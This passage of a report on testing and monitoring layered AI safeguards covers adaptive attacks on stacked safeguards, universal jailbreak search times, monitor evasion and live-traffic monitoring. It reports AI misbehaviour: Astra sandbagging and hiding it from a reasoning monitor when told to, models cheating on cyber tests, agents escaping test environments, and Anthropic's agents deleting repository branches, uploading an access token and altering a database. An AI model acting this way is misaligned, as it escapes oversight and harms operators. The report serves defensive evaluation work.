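| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it added to the other three judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

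Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, though some are changes of size rather than direction. The first matters a great deal to a buyer, because GPT-5.5 goes from easily the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. Each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred most often. The 1.3% and 5.2% joint miss rates above also count referrals as catches.

A company should plan around 9.8% if its coding agent runs overnight and goes ahead before anyone reads the referrals in the morning. The 1.4% figure is closer if trained reviewers are always on duty and actions wait for their decision, though the reviewers will also make mistakes.

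### An unrequested model

Yang requested the model Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, supplied the verdicts in 50 of 112 batches. In 12 of these batches, the switch followed a refusal by the model. In 36, the only sign of the switch was the field in each call's record that names the model used.

The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud computing collection, compared with 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. Yang had planned to analyse only the verdicts from whichever version answered most often. This would have left just 279 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also analysed the two versions separately. Yang does not explain the substitution.

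Yang later repeated the tests with fixed model versions. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, but the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. Sonnet 4.6 also raised far more false alarms, flagging 76 of the 379 harmless actions, although an earlier run recorded under the same version name had flagged only 6. The way testers present the cases can therefore change a layer's results even when the model stays the same. The overlap between layers varied much less, and pairs of judges were again worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers.

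Upgrading the model behind a check may weaken the check, even if the developer's own code stays the same. Recording which model handled each call takes almost no effort, and without that record, a test result may describe a layer the developer never meant to use.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Nobody was trying to get past Yang's layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead used automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

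- two filters that examine statistical features of the request's text;
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe;
- two probes, which look for signs of a harmful request in the model's internal activity;
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of a request and goes with the majority of the responses.

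They point out that "do these safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things, and that each needs its own experiment.

| Question | How to test it | Result with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful tasks past both safeguards? | Attack each safeguard separately, using prompts tailored to it | No pair clearly exceeded the agreement between attacks on the unprotected model |
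| Do both safeguards miss the same prompts? | Give both safeguards identical prompts | Four of the seven changed almost nothing |
| Can an attacker get past the whole stack? | Attack all the safeguards together | Without the guard model, attacks succeeded on 57% of tasks, against 47% predicted from separate tests |

Attacking each safeguard separately is the easier experiment, but the joint miss formula does not apply to its results. Two different prompts might each get the same harmful task past one safeguard, even though the other would have stopped that prompt.

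Attacks also succeed easily on some tasks whichever safeguard a model has, so attacks on two unrelated safeguards will tend to succeed on the same tasks. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times. The average correlation between runs was 0.620, and they used this as a baseline. The correlation between two safeguards would have to exceed it to count as evidence of a shared weakness. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed from each other by up to 0.094.

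This does not mean that the safeguards were independent. Most of them often failed together, but mainly because some tasks were easier than others. Among the pairs without the guard model, task difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. Yang made a similar calculation for the AI judges and got 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was measured and how referrals were scored. Neither study shows how much of the overlap comes from a flaw that the layers share. A company would need to know this to design a better second layer, though not to measure how much gets through.

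When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, one filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, not because they shared a subtle blind spot. Both let the model answer as it would have without them, which becomes obvious when the comparison includes the unprotected model. The same check can expose a safeguard that blocks many prompts but achieves little. On a second model, Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed the outcome, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

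### Attacks on the assembled stack

Testing safeguards separately overstated how well they worked together. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked each of the other six safeguards separately, and 47.3% of tasks got past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% of tasks succeeded. The best single safeguard let through 64.7%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

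Together, the seven safeguards made Vicuna refuse most harmless requests. Without safeguards, it refused 8 of 100. With all seven, it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400. A company that had tested each safeguard separately would have expected far fewer refusals, and would probably have learned of the problem from its customers.

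The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard, letting through only 3% of attacks. Its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, but they could not have been high with such unequal miss rates. They are also almost useless because the guard model had too few failures to compare with theirs.

Llama-2 made the same difficulty worse. It refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, and attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time. The three estimates of the baseline correlation were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to use. After two runs, the results seemed to confirm those from Vicuna, but the third run showed that they couldn't. None of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards, which is reassuring about those attacks but doesn't show how the layers overlap. The method works best for weak safeguards, because they produce plenty of failures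 to count. Alotaibi and Ahmed leave measuring strong ones as an open problem.

Even the guard model's 3% depended on the attack. A different automated method got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. That method was much less successful against the other six safeguards, so a developer who had used only one method would have reached a different view of which layer to rely on, depending on the method.

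Both target models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so they are very small and weak by current standards. The percentages should not be applied to a commercial system in late 2026. The methodological problems are more likely to carry over, particularly the gap between testing safeguards separately and attacking them together, which appeared on both models.

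### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers take five steps: state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, describe the planned safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or review it. Under the principles, developers can test all the safeguards combined or individual components. This is a weakness because a developer could follow the advice and still not know its safeguards' joint miss rate.

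Some companies give AISI's testers access that most attackers lack. OpenAI has let them switch off selected safeguards to examine parts of the system, and has shown them the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The testers may therefore succeed sooner than an outsider would.

AISI's main published measure is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found one for every system they had examined, but that the time needed was rising for some systems. For two models released six months apart, the time needed for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

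Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and progress elsewhere was slower. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a figure of about five hours for biological requests to one model, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request. More capable models did not resist attacks much better, and in a public competition capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on their defences.

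In 2026, AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI still found some in every round of testing before the launch, a few within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no figure for the effort required.

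The seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology and the six-hour figure from 2026 is for cybersecurity, and the testers' skill, tools and access may also have changed, so the two figures don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. One search is also a very small sample. If discoveries came at random at a steady rate, a seven-hour search would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven days. Several testers starting separately on the same system would give a much better estimate.

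Fixing each weakness and testing again shows that the particular weakness is gone, but not how many others remain. Testers kept finding new ones in GPT-5.6, which suggests that there were many. If AISI and a developer's own testers searched separately and then compared their lists, they could use the overlap to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many weaknesses neither had found, though it would probably be too low.

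FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures resistance in money, putting the cost of defeating a model's safeguards at $58 to more than $14,000. The upper figure is for the two strongest models, on which the testers found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, whereas AISI's figures come from experts, so neither can be converted into the other. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

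### When models recognise a test

All these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might refuse harmful requests more reliably than usual, which would make its refusal training look more effective than it is. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to hide a dangerous ability, and its developer might then decide that it needs fewer safeguards.

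AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were planning to sandbag, and found none. The search relied on what models wrote in their reasoning, so it could have missed a model that didn't write down its intentions. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI also described an agent in a restricted test environment that identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research activity, despite measures meant to prevent this.

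OpenAI has since tested how well models can hide sandbagging. When it told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning missed most cases, though the same monitor had caught nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if the model attempted it. In a separate test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made the monitor less effective, even without an instruction to evade it.

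These experiments show what Astra can do when asked, and are not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. AISI tested the model separately and found abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. AISI also had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The use of real tasks is a strength because it makes the test harder to distinguish from ordinary work. But Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaved better or because the monitor missed more, and OpenAI says in the same overview that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to plant known cases of misbehaviour by each model and measure how many the monitor catches.

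AI judges might have this problem, but fixed rules don't, since they give the same verdict on the same text whether or not it is a test. Yang found that the software used for one round of tests had shown the judges a list of note titles that named the project, so Yang repeated the round without the list. On the cloud computing collection, 85% to 95% of the verdicts stayed the same, depending on the judge, and none of the main conclusions changed.

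A more ordinary leak, from the human-written descriptions attached to some test actions, had a larger effect. These descriptions often revealed that the action was dangerous. DeepSeek's model missed none of the 87 harmful actions in the cloud computing collection when it could see the descriptions, but missed five or seven when it could not, depending on how referrals are counted. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges in the main tests because real attackers do not usually label their commands.

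### From test cases to real use

The choice of cases can also make a layer look better than it is. For the cloud computing collection, a second person checked 224 labels, and Yang's project discarded the 31 on which they disagreed. Discarding these cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes the ambiguous actions that a check is most likely to get wrong. Fixed cases also don't adapt to the safeguards, as a determined attacker would. Yang warns that a score near 2 for the rule layer and a judge offers no protection against someone who looks for actions that both miss.

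Tests can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, if the testers are much more skilled than the people it has to stop. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. But a popular model has many users and its attackers have no deadline, while AISI's testers work on one system for a limited time. An effort of seven hours is therefore reassuring about a casual user but much less so about an organised group. Readers can't interpret the figure without knowing which attackers the safeguard is supposed to stop, so AISI asks that question first.

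Scoring also adds errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether each attack had produced something harmful, but it gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers. Most of these were successful attacks. Counting them all as failures would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A person who reviewed 618 answers, most of them doubtful cases, also found more successes than the automated graders had.

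Monitors are similarly difficult to test because somebody has to choose the misbehaviour they will face. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing how one component of such an evaluation can undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable. The institute had also reported in July that models cheated in all of its tests of cybersecurity ability, so a high score may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

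Test environments also leave out some real-world conditions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that AISI's simulated networks for cyberattacks did not yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts. A model that completes an attack there might fail against a well-defended company. Some environments have also failed to contain the agents inside them.

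False alarm rates can change just as sharply between a test and real use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions. The same setting blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main benchmark, which were written to resemble the harmful ones. A company whose customers are chemists or security researchers may find its rate closer to 26% than to 1%, and would have to measure it on its own traffic.

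## Monitoring of AI systems in use

Cases from live use are unlabeled, unlike test cases. A company can easily count what its safeguards stop, but finding out what they let through takes extra work, including reading other people's conversations.

### What a company can record

Most of the useful records are cheap to keep. For the coding agent, they could include these:

| Layer | What to record | What a change could mean |
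|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refusals, and the model's version | Fewer refusals could mean fewer harmful requests or a weaker model |
| Test environment | Attempts to reach the network or open protected files | Any attempt that succeeds has found a hole |
| Automatic check | Blocks, overrides by staff, calls that return no verdict, and the check's version and settings | More overrides could mean more false alarms, or staff who have stopped trusting the check |
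| Log monitor and responders | Alerts, time from event to alert, time from alert to response, and the share of alerts that responders dismiss | More dismissals could mean more false alarms, or responders who have begun to skim |

Version records matter because a supplier can change a model without telling its customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 found that it had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. The change came to light on developer forums about a week after it began, and no monitoring system had raised an alert. Monitors that count errors could not have caught it, because the model was still returning answers. Tracking the length of the answers, or their similarity to earlier ones, might have revealed the change.

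Monitoring should include a separate count of calls that return no verdict. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as monitors while limiting how many tokens (short pieces of text) they could produce. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the allowance. Software that reads a blank answer as a default score will record these failures as ordinary results. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, gave valid scores to half of the harmless prompts at 46 tokens, but needed 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with attack text attached. A limit that seems to work on ordinary traffic could therefore fail mainly on attacks, though the attack prompts may have needed more tokens because they were longer.

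A company with outside customers can also count appeals, but people appeal only decisions they know about. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Appeals may rise after such a change even if the filter makes no more mistakes than before.

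### Why a count of alarms cannot reveal misses

Suppose the automatic check blocks 95 harmful commands on Monday and 95 on Tuesday. If the agent issued 100 harmful commands on Monday and 190 on Tuesday, the miss rate rose from 5% to 50% while the number of blocked commands stayed the same.

In general, if H is the number of harmful cases, L the number of harmless ones, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then on average:

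alarms = H(1 − m) + Lf

People who review the alarms can separate the two terms. They might find that 95 of Monday's alarms were real and 5,000 were false, so H(1 − m) is 95. But H could be 100 with a 5% miss rate, or 950 with a 90% miss rate. To find H, the company needs an estimate of m from another source. If m is 5% in a separate test, H is about 95/0.95, or 100.

Appeals don't help with this. A customer whose harmless request was blocked may complain, but one whose attack succeeded will not.

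### Finding what the layers missed

The most direct method is to have people review a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm. This works well for common failures but not for rare ones. The coding agent issues a million commands a day, and the check lets through about 995,000 of them, including 5 harmful ones. Reviewers who read 3,000 of these at random have only a 1.5% chance of seeing a harmful command. If they find none, they can conclude only that the check probably let through fewer than about 1,000 harmful commands that day.

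Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 commands on average to find one miss. With software commands, the only problem is the expense. With a chatbot, strangers would have to read 200,000 innocent people's messages to find one harmful request, which is very hard to justify for most kinds of misuse.

Reviewers can do better by concentrating on cases that the check nearly blocked. Suppose 4 of the 5 misses are among the 10,000 commands with the highest danger scores below the blocking line. Reading a random 2,500 of these will turn up one miss on average. Since this is a quarter of the group, each miss found represents about four in the whole group. The method relies on the check's scores still reflecting how dangerous commands are. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a change to the model beneath a filter and found that the filter's confidence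 was above 80% in 72% of its mistakes. Reviewers therefore still need to read a small random sample of the commands that the check scored as safe.

Planted test cases let a company test its safeguards without reducing any user's privacy. The company inserts known harmful commands into an agent's live traffic, aimed at dummy files so that they can do no damage, and doesn't tell the responders which ones they are. It then records which layers caught each command and how long the responders took. Because it knows how many commands it planted, it can calculate the share that were caught. The company must leave these cases out of its counts of real attacks, and the results apply only to the kinds of harm it thought to test.

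Real cases can be harder to catch than invented ones. gu-log (2026), a personal blog, gives Anthropic's figures for a classifier that vets the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The two groups contain different kinds of harm, and with only 52 cases the second rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Someone had to notice those 52 actions before Anthropic could test the classifier on them, so the hardest ones to notice are probably missing.

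Planted cases can also measure how well people catch dangerous actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how Anthropic compared this classifier with manual approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers before making the classifier the default for many customers in August 2026. According to Hyrax, a developer site, the testers stopped a dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Paid testers have less to lose than engineers working on their own code, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are. In real use, people approved 97% of requests for permission, but that rate alone does not show whether the requests were harmless or nobody was reading them.

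The same product hands control back to a person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If that person approves commands as readily as the testers did, the decision passes from a stronger layer to a weaker one just when something seems wrong. The blocks may make the person more alert, but the company would have to test this by planting dangerous commands after a handover.

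Running a second detector on the same traffic can also expose misses, and the overlap between the two gives a capture-recapture estimate of what both missed. Leong attacked one safety classifier until it scored 49 harmful prompts as safe. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them, and the best alternative flagged 46. The method is weaker against an attacker who knows about the second detector, who in another experiment got past both classifiers on 11 of 20 prompts. A second detector also raises false alarms. A language model used in this role flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts, which would be about 7,000 a day for the coding agent. A company could run the second detector on everything and have people review only a sample of the disagreements.

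Outside reports can reveal misses that no internal detector would find. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, as it explains in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A report like this is most useful if investigators trace the case back through every layer, using the versions in force at the time. They may find that:

- the layer never received the case;
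- it received the case but raised no alarm;
- it raised an alarm that nobody read;
- someone read the alarm but responded too late.

Each answer calls for a different repair. For example, a better filter would not help if nobody read the alarm. The company can also track what share of its confirmed cases outsiders reported first. A rising share is a warning sign, although it may only mean that outsiders have become better at spotting misuse.

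A company can trace a case only if it has kept the original conversation, perhaps for months. Keeping every conversation that long exposes all users to leaks and legal demands. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for flagged cases and a small sample, delete the rest quickly, and keep the verdicts and version numbers longer. But the company then loses the text of most cases that every layer missed, which are the ones it would most like to trace.

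### Telling drift from noise

Daily counts vary by chance. If the check blocks an average of 95 harmful commands a day and they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about √95, or 10, so a day with 80 is not unusual. Real traffic varies more than this because similar commands come in bursts and weekends differ from weekdays. A run of low days is more informative than one very low day. If the days were independent, ten in a row below the usual median would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

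A company that checks its figures every day with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate will also get a false alarm about once every 20 days when nothing has changed. To limit such alarms, Leong ran the whole monitoring procedure on 50 streams that contained no change and set the threshold so that few of them would trigger it.

Leong's monitor compares the scores a safety classifier gave the last 100 prompts with the scores it gave during an initial period. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of each group at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the shares is too big. This requires no labels. The monitor detected 87% of artificial changes while raising no alarm on matching streams without a change, and detection took about 40 prompts on average.

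However, the changes were large, and most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor can detect a change in the mix of traffic, but not that it can detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy. False alarms also rose 5.4-fold on varied traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on that traffic. An alarm from such a monitor is a reason to run planted cases, which can show whether the miss rate has changed.

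### A model update that weakens a filter

Suppose the company updates the model behind its coding agent. The old model deleted files with standard shell commands, while the new one tends to write a short Python script to delete them. The agent is no more dangerous than before, but the automatic check was trained on the old commands, so its miss rate rises from 5% to 20%.

| Daily figure | Before the update | After the update |
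|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands issued | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful commands blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless commands blocked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total blocks | 5,095 | 5,080 |
| Harmful commands let through | 5 | 20 |

Four times as many harmful commands now get through, but the total number of blocks has fallen by only 15. Chance alone would move that total by about 70 on a typical day, so nobody watching the total would notice the drop.

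The planted cases may not reveal the problem either. If the company wrote its 200 test commands before the update, they use the old wording, and the check still misses only 10. To find the problem, the company has to collect the new model's wording of the same 200 actions and test both versions. Suppose the check misses 10 actions in the old wording and 40 in the new, including 6 that it misses in both. Then it misses 34 actions only in the new wording and 4 only in the old. If the wording made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times.

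The log monitor also provides evidence, because it examines what happened to the files rather than how the agent worded the command. If it catches 60% of the harmful commands that the check allows, confirmed cases of this kind rise from 3 a day to 12. Within a week the company would have about 84 cases instead of 21, far too many to be due to chance. The version record would then show that the rise began on the day of the update.

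Sahoo and colleagues studied a related problem in filters that read a model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text inside the model) instead of its words. They trained simple filters to recognise toxic comments, then made small changes to the embeddings to imitate a model update. A filter's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A company that monitored confidence scores could easily have concluded that the filter still worked.

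The experiment used two small models and no real update, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. The size of the disturbance is also doubtful. They describe it as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise, applied to 896 dimensions, implies closer to 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can fail while its confidence stays high, but not how small a change is enough to cause this. Their advice to retrain and retest the filter after every model update is still sensible, because there is no reason to assume that the old filter will work on the updated model.

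### More attacks or better detection

When flags increase, the company needs to know whether attackers have become more active or its detector has improved. It can find out by running the old detector alongside the new one for a while. Suppose the old detector found 60 confirmed cases in June, and the new one finds 120 in July. If the old detector finds 66 in July's traffic, activity of the kind it can detect has risen by about 10%, and the better detector accounts for most of the remaining increase.

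The company can also run the new detector on June's traffic, if it kept the text. If the detector finds 108 cases, the rise to 120 is again about 10%. This comparison is better because the old detector may miss new methods of attack, but it requires the company to store a month of conversations. Reprocessing a random sample would give a rougher answer but intrude less on privacy.

Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, when it compared uploaded images with a database of known abuse material (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half it reported 5,005, and by then it was also using classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). Classifiers can recognise images that are in no database, so better detection may account for a large part of the eightfold rise. The totals don't separate the two methods. Separate counts of database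 matches for both periods would show how much the number of known images had changed.

Changes in the tools used to detect and score misuse can also distort estimates of how serious it has become. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and based the risk scores partly on the judgements of Anthropic's models and classifiers. An improvement in any of these tools could therefore change which accounts entered the study and how dangerous they looked. Scoring a random sample of all the banned accounts with one fixed system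 would remove some of the doubt, but better detection would still affect which accounts get banned.

### What developers publish

Anthropic has published account bans for three consecutive half-years, beginning with the figures for late 2024 in Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 1.4 |
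| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 1.2 |

The low rate of overturned bans is mildly reassuring about false alarms, but most banned users never appealed, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. The figures don't measure the miss rate. Bans fell by more than a third and then doubled, but the figures don't include the number of active accounts or the number that broke the rules, so it is impossible to say why. The description of the latest figures also lists a wider set of rules than before, including limits on which countries Anthropic serves. One person can also hold many accounts. Google found attackers using software that registers accounts automatically to get around bans, so a stricter policy could produce more accounts to ban without any increase in attackers.

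Threat reports describe selected cases in much more detail. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as notable and novel rather than typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts whole networks of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from Gemini, Google's AI model, with investigations of break-ins at other organisations.

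| Publisher | Period | Method | Figures | Missing denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Analysis of banned accounts with enough detail | 832 accounts | All accounts used for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | Investigators' choice of notable cases | Case studies in seven areas of harm | All cases found, and all cases missed |
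| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 | Investigations of networks | More than 40 networks | All networks misusing its models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | February to May 2026 | Gemini data, break-in investigations and research | Case studies, with no account totals | All misuse of Gemini |

These reports are good evidence of what attackers do. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, investigators learned about an influence operation's security precautions because its staff had asked ChatGPT to write their work reports. But it is hard to judge from such reports how often attackers succeed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, during the eight months its 2026 report covers. The report notes that Mythos has extra safeguards against such use. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred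 other models, or the monitors may have missed the attacks. Results from planted cases on the same models would help distinguish these explanations.

Some developers study ordinary use without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses a language model to extract the main features of each conversation, then groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. If the conversations are a random sample of all use, developers can estimate each group's share of that use, which they cannot do from threat reports because those don't include total use. Clio may still miss rare misuse because it leaves out small groups to help protect privacy.

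The protection is imperfect too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on Clio in which someone who already knows a little about a user, such as one medical symptom, tries to learn the user's disease from the summaries. The model included private details in the extracted features despite instructions to leave them out. In one test, the attack recovered private information from 39% of the targeted chats. In another, it identified the disease of up to 71% of targeted users, about twice the success rate of guessing without the summaries. A developer that publishes such summaries or shares them with outsiders should therefore treat them as personal data.

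Accounts of monitoring inside the companies are less systematic. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness. Engineers can use such examples to decide what to plant as test cases, but calculating how often agents misbehave would require the number of actions they took and an estimate of the incidents nobody noticed.

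### Where monitoring does not reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor it and the user can remove its built-in safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, adds that powerful open-weight models are involved in many misuse incidents. A fall in misuse on a company's own service may therefore mean that attackers have moved to a model nobody monitors. Evidence about these models has to come from victims, police, online platforms and other outsiders.

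Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have contracts that require the developer to delete their data immediately. The developer can still run a filter as each request passes through, but it can't later review a random sample, apply a new detector to old traffic or trace an outside report. It could keep the filter's verdicts and the version numbers without the text. It could then see that the filter blocked fewer requests after an update, but not whether the filter had begun to miss requests it should have blocked. The customer may have its own logs and is often better placed to review them, since its staff already have permission to see the data.

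Attackers can also divide their work among providers. If three companies each investigate an account after ten suspicious requests in a week, a group that sends eight a week to each will never reach the threshold, despite sending 24 in total. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers were increasingly using several models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found one group pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through a single relay. Google also discovered that criminals were planning a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. It was confident that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write code to exploit it, but did not believe the model was Gemini, in which case even perfect monitoring of Gemini would have missed the attack.

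Companies can respond by sharing information, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Passing on whole conversations would expose many innocent users if the suspicion were wrong. Sharing the web addresses, malware fingerprints and account details linked to a confirmed attack gives investigators much of what they need while revealing less private information. Stolen accounts remain difficult to deal with because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

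Reports on customer use can also leave out a company's own agents, which may have access to its code, computers and unreleased models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so their staff may struggle to check whether the oversight works. Privacy is a smaller obstacle to monitoring these agents than to monitoring customers, because the company owns most of the data and can tell its employees what it records. To test the AI overseer, the company can plant harmful actions among its agents' real ones and have people review a random sample of what the overseer approved.

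## Incident reports and what their counts can show

Some failures that a company's monitors miss become known because a victim complains or an outsider finds traces of them. Several organisations collect these cases, and a few laws require developers to report the worst of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or a near miss that could have done so. It found no agreed definition of the term as of July 2025. The main press-based collections and the reporting laws mostly leave out near misses, although these are often the most useful cases for judging layers of safeguards.

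### How an event becomes a record

An event enters a public database only if someone notices it, tells other people and persuades an editor that it qualifies as an incident. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, takes submissions from the public, most of them press articles. In its 2024 explainer for *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described such databases as relying mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more volunteers rather than more incidents.

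*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that a collection of incidents can help prevent repeats only as far as its metadata (the structured facts attached to each case) allows. These facts include little about safeguard layers. The news site Cybernews analysed the 346 incidents recorded in 2025 and found that 179 involved a faked voice, video or image, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. Most entries named no particular AI system, so they can't be used to tell whose refusal training or content filter failed.

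Other entries have little to do with AI safeguards. In September 2026, the newest case on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1,697. It was about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The layer that failed was presumably the police department's control over who may search for what.

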